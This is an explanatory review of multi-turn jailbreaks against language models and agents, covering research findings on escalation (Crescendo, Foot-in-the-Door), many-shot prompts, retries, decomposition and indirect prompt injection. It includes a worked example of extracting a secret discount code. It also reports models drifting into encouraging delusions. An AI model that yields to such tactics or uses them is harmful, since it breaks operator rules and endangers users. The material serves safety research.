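# Multi-turn jailbreaks and how agent scaffolding changes their risk

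## Conversations, jailbreaks and agents: the basic concepts

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its safety training or rules forbid. A single-turn jailbreak uses one message. A multi-turn jailbreak uses several, each of which can build on the model's earlier answers, so often no single message reveals the user's goal.

Language models now also work as agents. Software called a scaffold gives the model tools and keeps it working through a long task without a person prompting each step. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker can use a scaffold to run a model that writes the attack messages, and the model under attack may also run in a scaffold, with access to files, accounts or payments.

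### How a model takes part in a conversation

A large language model takes text in and produces text. Between calls it retains nothing. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's program sends the full history with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same arrangement for that company's models. So when a person types a third message, the model receives the first message, its own first reply, the second message, its second reply and the third message, all as one input. (Anthropic is testing a feature that stores the conversation on its side for a short time. That saves the program from resending it, but the model still needs the earlier turns in order to continue from them.)

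The model's own replies are therefore part of its input, and each paragraph it writes helps determine the next. In an ordinary chat window, a user cannot write the model's replies but can influence them through questions, and the resulting replies influence later ones. Developers with direct access can also write replies themselves, because Anthropic's interface accepts earlier "assistant" turns that Claude never wrote.

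The company that deploys the model, called the operator, usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's first message. These instructions are also text in the same input. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

Refusals come from training. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text from a large body of internet writing, which gives it no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers then train it on a smaller set of ideal answers. After that, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. If the ideal answers and the comparisons favour declining requests for weapon instructions,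 the model learns to decline them. This learned tendency depends on the whole input, including earlier messages in the conversation. Many providers add separate filters that screen messages and replies. An operator's own rules are often backed only by a line in the system prompt and the model's general training to follow instructions.

### The attack as a loop

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, write one step of the exchange as

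r_t = M(q_t | H_(t−1))

Here M is the target model, q_t is the attacker's message at turn t, r_t is the reply, and H_(t−1) is the history, that is, all earlier pairs of messages and replies. Adding the new pair to the history gives H_t. The attacker's goal x stays fixed throughout. A judge, which may be a person or a program, gives the reply or the whole history a score s_t for how far it meets x. Under the stopping rule in *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), the attack succeeds at the first turn where s_t reaches a set threshold, and it fails if that has not happened by turn N, the last one allowed.

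For example, an online shop's chat assistant might have a staff discount code in its system prompt, with an instruction never to reveal it. The goal x is to obtain the code. A tester allows five turns and uses a judge that scores from 1 to 5, with 5 as the threshold.

At turn 1 the customer asks for the code outright, the assistant declines, and the judge gives a score of 1. At turn 2 the customer asks how the shop's discounts work, and the assistant mentions that staff have their own code, which the judge scores as a 2. At turn 3 the customer follows up by asking what such codes look like. The assistant answers that they consist of a season and a year, which the judge scores as a 3. The history now contains most of the secret in the assistant's own words, and the customer gets the rest at turn 4 with a short follow-up that might look harmless if read alone. The judge gives a 5 and the loop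 stops.

Between turns, the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' scheme can advance, retry the current turn with a reworded message, restart from an earlier point, or stop. Restarting is useful because the model is stateless. If the customer opens a new chat, the refusal at turn 1 is no longer in the history the model receives. Li and colleagues divide the attacker's thinking into two steps, first revising a strategy based on everything so far and then writing the next message to fit it. Their version also covers several conversations running in parallel, where the attacker uses what it learns in one to guide the others.

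The judge is part of the test rather than the shop's system. Li and colleagues distinguish it from the monitor, their term for any safeguard the deployed system can apply. A monitor's observation scope is how much of the interaction it covers, which may be one turn, one session (a continuous conversation with its own history) or several linked sessions. In tests, many automated attacks also use the judge's scores to select their next attempt. A real attacker would work without a judge and try the code at the shop's checkout to see whether the attack had succeeded.

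### Attack success rate, judge and budget

Testers run this loop on a list of harmful requests and report the attack success rate, which is the share of requests for which it succeeds. For example, Zhang and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection. The rate depends on the model, the attack, and two decisions by the tester.

The choice of judge can change whether and when a jailbreak counts as successful. In the shop example, a program that searches the replies for the exact code records a success at turn 4. Given the same transcript, a judge that checks whether the assistant gave away confidential information might record a success at turn 3, and would also count a conversation that ended there as a success.

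The other is the budget, which is the number of turns, retries, restarts and calls the attacker may use. With the strict judge and a limit of three turns, the same conversation counts as a failure. Restarts matter even more. If an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding in each conversation, independently of the others, an attacker who can start twenty conversations has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A reader who sees the 64% figure without the budget learns almost nothing about the assistant. Zhang and colleagues found that holding judges and budgets fixed changed which attacks ranked highest.

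*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens comparing attack success rates to comparing survival rates in a clinical trial. Survival rates of 65% on a new treatment and 40% on the old one don't show that the new one is better if the first was measured after two years and the second after three. The paper treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which is defined only once the tester has fixed what counts as success, which population of requests the test represents, and the conditions the attacker works under. Two rates support a comparison when their underlying probabilities are comparable and each test measures its own probability accurately. Unequal budgets can break the first condition, and a judge that mislabels replies breaks the second, and a larger sample fixes neither problem. A precise criterion can also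 be worthless, as in the paper's example of a test that counts a reply as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus".

### The parts of an agent scaffold

A bare model answers one prompt and stops. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open models, admits that the vocabulary for the rest is unsettled. Some developers reserve "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from, and "harness" for the code that runs it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. In the broad sense, a scaffold is everything around the model that turns it into an agent. The shop might extend its assistant like this:

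| Part | What it does | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions and describes the tools | Help customers, keep the staff code secret |
| Planner | Divides a goal into steps | Find the order, check the delivery, settle compensation |
| Tools | Run functions that the model requests | Order lookup, refunds, email |
| History of actions | Returns each tool call and its result to the model's input | "Parcel six days late" |
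| Memory | Stores notes outside the session and retrieves them later | This customer's earlier complaints |
| Automatic continuation | Calls the model again after each step until a stopping condition holds | Carries on until the case is closed |

The model queries the order database only through the scaffold. It writes a request in a fixed format, and the scaffold runs the lookup, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. In the notation above, H now contains tool calls and their results as well as messages. One sentence from a customer can trigger dozens of model calls that nobody reads as they happen.

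This means a judge also has to look beyond the agent's final message. Anthropic separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who surveyed jailbreaks of agents, stress that a safe final response does not guarantee safe planning, memory or tool use. For example, the shop's assistant could issue a refund and then, three steps later, decline it in its last message.

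### The attacker's scaffold and the target's scaffold

An attacker can use a scaffold to automate an attack. NIST describes automated red teaming (deliberate attacks meant to find a system's flaws) as using an attacker model, a target model and a judge. It requires only the ability to send queries, and no person has to revise the messages. Crescendo, an early multi-turn attack that starts from harmless-looking prompts, began as a manual technique before its developers automated it with a second language model. A model that writes the messages, reads the replies and decides what to try next is an attacker agent. Its target may be a plain chatbot, in which case the attacker's scaffold mainly makes the attempts cheaper, faster and more persistent, without giving the chatbot any new capabilities.

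A scaffold can also be built around the target model. The attacker may still be one person typing by hand, and each attempt takes as much effort as it would against a chatbot. But a successful jailbreak can now lead to an action, such as issuing a refund, as well as text. The model also works from a history containing a lot of material that the user did not write. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models running as chatbots.

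An attacker agent can target another agent, which makes it easy to attribute one scaffold's effect to the other. Evidence that automation finds more jailbreaks does not show that agents are easier to jailbreak, or the reverse. The remedies also differ. The shop can remove its own assistant's refund tool or require a person to approve each refund. It cannot control the attacker's software and can only make attempts harder, for instance by limiting how many queries an account may send.

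### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Once an agent reads web pages, emails and documents, people other than its user can put text in front of the model. A seller on the shop's marketplace might hide an instruction in a product description, telling any assistant that reads it to recommend the seller's goods or send customer details to some address. The customer who asked about the product did nothing wrong and may be the victim. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, and NIST distinguishes it from a jailbreak by the attacker, who is a third party rather than the system's primary user. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the adversaries in the same way and notes that people often conflate the two attacks. In March 2024 the blogger Simon Willison (2024) was already objecting to people who wrote "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking.

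Other sources define jailbreaking differently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it by harmful content, such as instructions for building weapons, and a discount code would hardly count. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) would call the customer's trick direct prompt injection, because the user gets the agent to do something that conflicts with its operator's instructions but would be acceptable in another setting, such as giving the code to a member of staff. It reserves the term "jailbreak" for attempts to make the agent do something it should do for nobody. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of injection techniques, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by how it works, namely by overriding a trusted instruction. Some attacks are therefore both, but a role-play trick on a model with no system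 prompt is only a jailbreak, because there is no trusted instruction to override.

For multi-turn attacks, the most useful way to distinguish jailbreaks from injections is probably by who the attacker is, because that determines whether the loop applies. A user who attacks sends q_t, reads r_t and adapts, in much the same way whether the rule under attack came from safety training or from the shop's system prompt. NIST's definition of a jailbreak fits this wider sense, since it counts system prompts among the restrictions that can be circumvented. The marketplace seller usually writes the text once, in advance, and never sees the reply. Defences also depend on who the attacker is. Suspending the account behind the conversation may stop a jailbreaker, but after an injection it punishes the customer. The distinction rests on who wrote the text, not how it arrived, so a customer who uploads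 a document containing instructions they planted is still a user attacking the assistant, even though the technique is the seller's.

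## Why a model grants over several turns what it refuses at once

When a model refuses a request at turn 1 and grants it at turn 5, its training hasn't changed, but its input includes the earlier messages and replies, and the final message may look nothing like the original request. Researchers have tried to find out which of these differences matters by deleting earlier turns, examining the model's internal activity, and running very long conversations. Some of these experiments establish a cause, while others show only a correlation.

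### Spreading a goal over one conversation

The most familiar method is escalation, in which the user starts with a harmless request and moves towards the forbidden one in steps, as the customer who wanted the shop's discount code did.

A user can also keep the request the same but change its context, for example by presenting it as part of a novel or a professional task. The user can build this framing over several turns, so that the eventual request looks like the next step in the project.

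Decomposition divides a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless. Inside one conversation the parts stay together in the history, and the last message may only ask the model to combine them. (Parts sent to separate sessions are harder to connect, because no single input contains them all.)

After a refusal, the user can retry or restart, as in the attack loop, or switch to a safer topic for a while. Users often combine these methods in one conversation.

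### Crescendo and the human red teamers

Escalation became a defined attack in 2024, when Microsoft researchers released Crescendo, which they presented at USENIX Security the following year. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2025) describes the attack as opening with a general question about a subject and then escalating by referring to the model's replies. The title illustrates the technique because it names no subject and uses "that" to refer to whatever the model has just written.

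Working by hand, the researchers obtained most of 15 forbidden outputs from each model they tried, including GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude 3. *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025), an article about the same project, reports that an automated version of the attack succeeded at least once on 49 of 50 test requests against GPT-4 and on all 50 against Gemini Pro. The average success rates were 56.2% and 82.6%. These models are long out of date, so the figures are only of historical interest, but later researchers have kept using Crescendo as a test case.

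*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), from Scale AI and UC Berkeley, tested experienced human red teamers against defences that had done well against automated single-turn attacks. The red teamers tried to get four hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, to comply with 240 requests from HarmBench. They used an ordinary chat window, where they could type messages and choose between three settings for how random the model's wording would be, but could not see the model's internals or edit its replies.

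One red teamer had up to 30 minutes for each request. If the result was partial, a second red teamer started afresh without seeing the first attempt. A reviewer checked apparent successes. If the reviewer rejected one, a third red teamer tried the request and another reviewer checked the result. GPT-4o then applied HarmBench's criteria as a final filter. The table shows the percentage of requests on which each kind of attack succeeded.

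| Defence | Human red teamers | Best single automated attack | Any of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| DeRTa | 87.9 | 35.0 | 68.3 |
| Cygnet | 70.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline claim is that human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with reported single-digit success rates under automated single-turn attacks. This claim fits latent adversarial training and Cygnet well, although the automated figures for Cygnet, a closed system, come from its developers' own tests. The 70% figure is too high for circuit breakers, and DeRTa was weak against automated attacks too.

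The team published its successful attempts as Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, a dataset of 537 conversations with 2,912 prompts, or about 5.4 prompts per conversation. Each entry records the main tactic, the time taken and the red teamer's comments. The team removed the model's replies and the most sensitive conversations before release. On HarmBench, 91.6% of successful attempts took more than one turn, and the average successful attempt took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes, depending on the defence.

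A smaller test used a model whose developers had tried to erase its knowledge of hazardous biology. Over 240 hours of work on 43 questions, the red teamers recovered answers at a rate 25.6 percentage points higher than all six automated attacks combined.

None of this proves that the extra turns made the difference. The human attacks had more turns than the automated ones, but they also had human judgement, generous time limits and up to three attempts by different red teamers. Li, Han and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison, and suggest that a later study could restrict red teamers to a single turn. Later studies ran controlled comparisons of escalation with plain repetition, which bear on how much of the success comes from extra attempts.

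### Taking away the earlier turns

A more direct test is to delete earlier turns and keep everything else the same. Russinovich and Salem did this with a mild task, getting Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from 2023, to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They asked a broad historical question, then a narrower one about the word, and then requested a paragraph that referred to the word only as "it". When the conversation included all three messages, the model complied 99.9% of the time. Without the broad question, compliance fell to 17.3%. When they kept both questions but named the word outright in the final request, the model complied less than 1% of the time.

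Each comparison changed only one thing, so these results show cause and effect, though only for a trivial task on an old model. They also show that a favourable history works only if the final message relies on it and avoids stating the request plainly.

Russinovich and Salem liken the effect to the "foot-in-the-door" technique from psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The comparison describes the pattern, but a language model may have no counterpart to whatever makes people behave consistently. Their other tests fit a simpler explanation, that a model trained to predict text tends to continue in the manner of the text before it. When they added angry sentences after a friendly opening line, Llama 2 became more likely to continue with a swear word. When they deleted the most influential sentence from a reply that had led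 to a successful attack, the probability of success stayed high, so the effect seems to come more from the accumulated text than from any one sentence.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, edited the history more systematically, keeping the final request fixed and varying the turns before it. Shuffling the earlier turns or cutting some of them substantially reduced compliance. Inserting a refusal also reduced it, most strongly when the refusal came late or replaced the opening turn. Because a refusal left in the history makes another more likely, an attacker has good reason to go back to the point before the refusal instead of arguing with it.

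Inserting refusals is probably the cleanest of these tests, because shuffling a conversation also makes it less coherent, and a model might fail to comply with an incoherent conversation for reasons that have little to do with safety. Keeping only the last turn produced more compliance than keeping the last two, which doesn't fit a simple story of accumulation. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the middle of a conversation becomes noise once its opening is gone.

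When the same team removed the history from its full attack on Llama 3 8B, turning the conversation into separate single-turn requests, the success rate fell from 94% to about 70%. History therefore caused part of the success, but most of it survived without any conversation, presumably because of how the attack framed its requests and how often it retried. Removing the framing while keeping the history lowered the success rate by 17.8 points, and removing the retries instead lowered it by 19.7. These results support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that the failures fundamentally depend on accumulated history.

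### What changes inside the model

A model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers. These lists, called internal representations, determine what the model writes next. Passages with similar content tend to produce similar lists, so researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the representations of harmful passages from those of harmless ones.

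The circuit breakers defence, one of the four that the red teamers attacked, changes these representations. It retrains the model on examples of harmful exchanges so that the model's representations of them point in a very different direction from before. When the retrained model starts to write something harmful, its output tends to break down into nonsense. This lowered the average success rate of single-turn attacks not used in training to 3.8%.

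*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025), from a second Microsoft team, examines why the defence fails in conversation. The team ran automated Crescendo attacks with ten harmful goals, making 20 attempts at each. Each attempt allowed up to ten turns and up to ten returns to an earlier point in the conversation. The attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time against the ordinary Llama 3 8B and 54.2% of the time against the version with circuit breakers, where the rate ranged from 7.1% to 94.4% depending on the goal. The automated judge's verdicts did not always match the researchers' definition of success, so they carried out five successful attacks by hand for the detailed analysis.

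They trained their probes on 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful single-turn exchanges, and the probes classified more than 99% of tokens correctly on held-out examples. They then fed the final, harmful answer from each of the five conversations back to the model word for word, varying only how much of the conversation came before it. At k = 1 the model received just the last message and the answer, at k = 2 the last two exchanges, and so on up to the full conversation. Since the answer never changed, any change in the probes' classification must have come from the history.

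As k increased, the probes generally classified fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. The sharpest drop usually came between k = 1 and k = 2, although a conversation about firearms was an exception. When the researchers replaced the Crescendo conversation with a blunt statement of the goal, the probes, which read the model's internal representations, classified many more tokens of the same answer as harmful.

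Circuit breakers trained on single exchanges can fail over several turns, partly because they respond to representations like those in their training examples. Each prompt in a Crescendo conversation contains little that is explicitly harmful, and the model's representations stay close to those of ordinary requests. By the last turn, the model has everything it needs to produce the forbidden answer, but its representations are still too far from those of the harmful examples to trigger the defence.

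Two further tests looked at the role of the model's own replies. In one, the researchers pasted the whole conversation into a single user message, so the earlier answers were no longer marked as the model's own, and the probe readings were nearly identical. This weakens the foot-in-the-door comparison, at least if the comparison means that the model complies to stay consistent with its earlier answers. In the other test, they blocked the influence of the earlier replies on the final answer. In some conversations the probes then classified more of the answer as harmful, and in others little changed.

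The conversation may still matter in practice, because an attacker who wanted to paste a finished dialogue into one message would need to write the model's side of it, which often contains the information the attacker lacks.

Bullwinkel and colleagues seem right to call their account "a possible explanation". They varied the history and held the answer fixed, which showed that history changes the representations. To show that this change makes the model comply, they would have had to alter the representations directly and check whether refusals return. The probe may also be detecting some other difference between single exchanges and long conversations. All five conversations were successful attacks, so there were no failed ones to compare them with.

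Li, Zhang and colleagues measured a different internal signal. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found a direction in models' representations associated with refusing, and had shown that suppressing it stops models from refusing. During a multi-turn attack on Llama 3 8B, the signal along this direction fell from 2.35 for the plain request to 0.13 after one turn, then to 0.08 and roughly zero. Nearly all of the drop came at the first turn, so the change looks abrupt rather than gradual. The link with compliance is again a correlation within the conversation, although Arditi and colleagues' intervention makes a causal role more plausible here.

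Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did change the representations and observe the result. They had three open-weight models play 275 characters and compared the resulting activity with that of each model's normal assistant role. The difference gave them a direction, the Assistant Axis, that measures how close a model is to its default behaviour. They then set a floor for it in two of the models. At chosen layers, whenever the value fell too low, they applied the correction

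h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the representation, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it, and τ is the floor. If the position is at or above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula raises it to τ. With suitable settings, applying this floor reduced harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. This is causal evidence that this kind of internal shift contributes to jailbreaks. But the jailbreaks in that test assigned the role first, then asked one question, so the result is weaker evidence about gradual escalation.

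### Learning from examples in the input

Models can pick up a task from examples in their input, without retraining. If the input contains a few English sentences with French translations, the model will usually translate the next sentence too. This is called in-context learning, and it may explain part of why a model grants over a long conversation what it refuses at once, since each compliant reply becomes an example of compliance.

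Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested an extreme version in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a 2024 paper led from Anthropic. They sent a single prompt containing a fake dialogue, in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, followed by the real question. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed with five examples but worked consistently with 256. On a test of malevolent personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models tested, which dated from 2023 and included GPT-4 and Llama 2.

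The effect followed a power law in the number of examples n:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side measures how unlikely the harmful reply is on average, and approaches zero as the reply becomes certain. C sets the starting height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls as examples accumulate, and K sets the level at which it flattens out. The researchers found the same form of curve on harmless tasks such as trivia questions, and took this as evidence that many-shot jailbreaking uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, developers may struggle to remove the weakness without damaging a very useful ability.

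Standard safety training moved the curve but did not make it less steep. Suppose, for example, that K is zero and training doubles C. An attacker who previously used n examples now needs m to reach the same level, where 2C·m^(−α) = C·n^(−α), so m = 2^(1/α)·n. If α were 0.5, the attacker would need four times as many examples. Such training makes the attack longer and more expensive, but a long enough prompt still works.

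Anil and colleagues controlled the number of examples, so their evidence that examples cause harmful replies is good. Similar curves suggest, but don't directly show, that the mechanism is the same as in harmless tasks. A many-shot prompt differs from a conversation because the attacker also writes the assistant's side, which ordinary chat windows don't allow. The successful human attacks of 2024 averaged five or six prompts, and fake examples had no effect on Claude 2.0 at that length. In-context learning of this sort therefore doesn't explain short escalations well on its own, though it could matter more in conversations with dozens of compliant replies.

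### How much length itself matters

In tests where the user keeps pushing, long conversations lead to unsafe replies. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open-weight models, from OpenAI, Meta and Google, by having one copy of a model play a user with a fixed harmful goal while another copy answered. One goal was about specialised medical advice and the other about weapons. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

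The study counts each message as one step of depth, so a conversation of depth 101 contains 51 replies. First replies were safe 85% to 100% of the time. The range was 38% to 61% at depth 11 and 15% to 44% at depth 101. Most of the decline came within the first six replies, when the average safe share across the six combinations of model and goal fell from 96% to 49%. It fell to 31% over the next 45 replies.

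In some stretches of conversation, the classifier rated the user's messages as increasingly safe while the replies became less safe. More harmful messages therefore cannot explain the whole decline, and something earlier in the conversation probably contributes. Salmani and Lewis qualify this inference because a message that looks innocent can still pursue a harmful goal. They also say that the study does not isolate the effect of length, because the number of turns, the user's pressure and the model's earlier concessions all grow together. The measure also includes replies after the first unsafe one, so part of the decline may come from a single breach that continued over later turns. The exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight because the study used two prompts and one automated judge.

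Adding length without pressure has less regular effects. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), a study of agents with long inputs, found that refusal rates shifted unpredictably as the researchers added padding, and rose significantly in some models. The type and position of the padding also mattered. One possible explanation in the paper is that developers train mainly on short sequences, which makes long tasks unfamiliar. That would predict erratic behaviour more than a steady decline in refusals.

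Length causes a more consistent problem for filters that run separately from the chat model. *LongGuard* (2026) reports that the share of unsafe material such filters caught fell by about 50 percentage points on average as the text grew from roughly 250 to 32,000 tokens. Detection fell from 76% to 25% when the added text was harmless filler around a harmful passage, but only from 85% to 68% when the harmful passage was repeated to fill the space. Dilution is therefore the main cause, though length itself has a smaller effect. The comparison is causal, but it tested only filters, and a chat model's refusals may weaken for a different reason.

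### Long conversations without an attacker

Safeguards can also weaken when nobody is trying to defeat them. OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* in August 2025, after people had used ChatGPT during acute crises. The company wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later gives an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI based this on observations from deployment and offered no measurements or mechanism, so the cause is uncertain.

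Lu and colleagues provide some of the missing detail, though for other models. They had frontier models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with three open-weight models. The open-weight models stayed close to their default assistant behaviour in coding and writing conversations. They drifted well away from it, without any jailbreak, in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. In separate case studies, models that had drifted encouraged a user's delusions or supported a distressed user's withdrawal from other people. The replies improved when the researchers replayed those conversations with the floor on the Assistant Axis.

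The drift is less cumulative than the word suggests. The latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. A model may stay far from its default mainly because the user keeps sending messages that put it there. Practical questions could also bring it back. In one conversation that began with a role-play jailbreak, the model returned to its normal range after several requests for ordinary explanations, and then refused the next harmful question about half the time.

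A model's drift from its default persona is only moderately correlated with harm. In a two-turn test, the correlation between the model's position after the first turn and the rate of harmful replies on the second was 0.39 to 0.52. A model playing an angel moved about as far from the default as one playing a demon, but gave fewer harmful answers. Drift therefore seems to make harmful answers possible without determining whether they occur.

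OpenAI has since estimated, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations about self-harm and suicide, selected because they were likely to cause failures. In May 2026 it described further training to help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges gradually, including cases where earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

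These results come from internal tests, and OpenAI gives no starting rates for the 2026 improvements, so readers can't tell how often the model still fails. The results do suggest that safeguards weaken over a long conversation at least partly because of a gap in training, which developers can reduce. The work covers only self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may later try similar methods in biology and cyber security, which are more typical targets for jailbreaks.

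## How much of the success comes from extra attempts

The simplest explanation for the success of multi-turn attacks is that they give the attacker more tries. A five-turn conversation produces five replies, and a forbidden answer in any of them usually counts as a success. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its automated attack succeeded 86% of the time over five turns and 35% in a single turn, and attributes the gap to the attacker's ability to adapt during the conversation. But if one try succeeds 35% of the time, five separate tries with no learning between them could succeed on as many as 88% of requests. To find out whether the conversation itself helps, researchers have to give single-turn and multi-turn attacks the same number of tries.

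### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then each one fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50, even though the fiftieth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first.

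The formula can also badly overstate the value of trying again. A tester usually knows only the average success rate over a list of requests, and an average of 5% can arise in several ways. Every request might have a 5% chance of succeeding, or 5% of the requests might succeed every time and the rest never. In the second case, fifty attempts at each request achieve no more than one attempt would. The table shows these two cases and one in between.

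| Chances behind an average of 5% | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 5% chance | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| Half have a 10% chance, half have none | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| 5% always succeed, the rest never do | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If attempts are independent and request i has chance p_i of succeeding on each one, the expected success rate after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k over all requests. This rate can't exceed what the simple formula gives for the mean chance, because an extra attempt adds less to a request that is already likely to succeed.

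Attempts may also depend on each other. An attacker who learns from failures can exceed the ceiling. But Li, Zhang and colleagues found that a refusal left in the history makes another refusal more likely, so an attacker who keeps retrying in the same conversation may fall well short of the ceiling.

Real lists of requests do seem to vary in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues ran two attacks up to 15 times on 159 requests, dropping each request once it had succeeded, and some never succeeded. Those requests may be impossible for the attacks or merely difficult, since a request with a 1% chance of success per run would fail all 15 runs about 86% of the time.

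One of the two attacks reused Crescendo's single fixed strategy and relied on random variation in the attacker model's wording to make each run different. The other used a new strategy on each run, drawn from fifteen planned in advance. The fixed strategy reached a high success rate within the first few runs. The planned strategies climbed more slowly but ended at a similar rate.

Some researchers now report the effect of retries. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 10,389 multi-turn attack prompts, gives the share of prompts that succeed within 1, 5 and 10 trials. These figures show how much retrying adds, which a single success rate can't. A steep rise means that many prompts have a moderate chance of working on each trial, while a flat share means that the same prompts succeed each time and retrying adds little.

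### Escalation against repetition

*SoK*, the survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, compares escalation with plain persistence by testing 100 harmful requests in three ways. The direct attack used a single request. The repetition attack repeated the request with slight rewording after each refusal, up to ten times. The escalation attack was Foot-in-the-Door, a 2025 method that starts with safe related topics and moves to more sensitive ones over up to ten turns. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and an attack succeeded if at least one reply scored 4 or higher.

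The table gives success rates in per cent for four models from 2024. The last column is calculated rather than measured, by applying the repeated-attempts formula to the direct rate with k = 10.

| Target model | Direct | Repetition | Escalation | Ceiling for ten independent direct attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34 | 37 | 96 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43 | 45 | 82 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 18 | 71 | 72 |
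| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 9 | 44 | 40 |

On GPT-4o, a direct request succeeded in 12% of cases, repetition in 18% and escalation in 71%. Across the four models, repetition raised the success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points over a direct request, while escalation raised it by 39 to 62. Sending more messages does not by itself explain escalation's advantage.

But the repetition took place inside one dialogue, where each request followed the earlier refusals. Ten fresh chats, without those refusals, might succeed much more often than ten requests in a row, but the experiment didn't test this. The last column shows the most that ten independent direct attempts could achieve. Escalation stayed below that ceiling on three of the models and exceeded it on Llama 3.3 70B by only four requests out of 100, which could easily be chance.

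Fresh chats would probably fall well short of the ceiling, because the ceiling assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed. Repetition may have added little because the same few requests succeed each time, or because the model becomes less likely to comply after it has refused. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It supports the claim that escalating works better than repeating a request in the same chat, but it provides less evidence about whether escalating works better than starting a new chat.

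Escalation may also have had more contact with the target model than repetition did. The original Foot-in-the-Door program queries the target directly to check for a refusal, a step Zhang and colleagues removed when they rebuilt the program for their own comparison. *SoK* used the original program with its default settings, and the ten-turn limit may not have included these extra queries.

A second experiment in the survey controls the number of turns more tightly by keeping it the same in all three conditions. Before each of 50 final requests, the researchers asked a series of preliminary questions labeled by how harmful they were. The questions became steadily more harmful in one condition, stayed mild in another, and came in mixed order in the third.

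On Llama 3, the rising order succeeded on 82% of the final requests, compared with 46% for mild questions and 48% for mixed order. Over 50 requests, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and extra turns can't explain it because there were none. On Gemma 2 9B, the rising order reached 72% and the mixed order 66%, a difference of three requests. On two versions of Vicuna, an older open model, mild questions did exactly as well as rising ones, while mixed order did much worse. A gradual rise therefore helps against some models but not others, though the survey describes the rising order as strongest on all seven models.

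### Fifty interactions or ten

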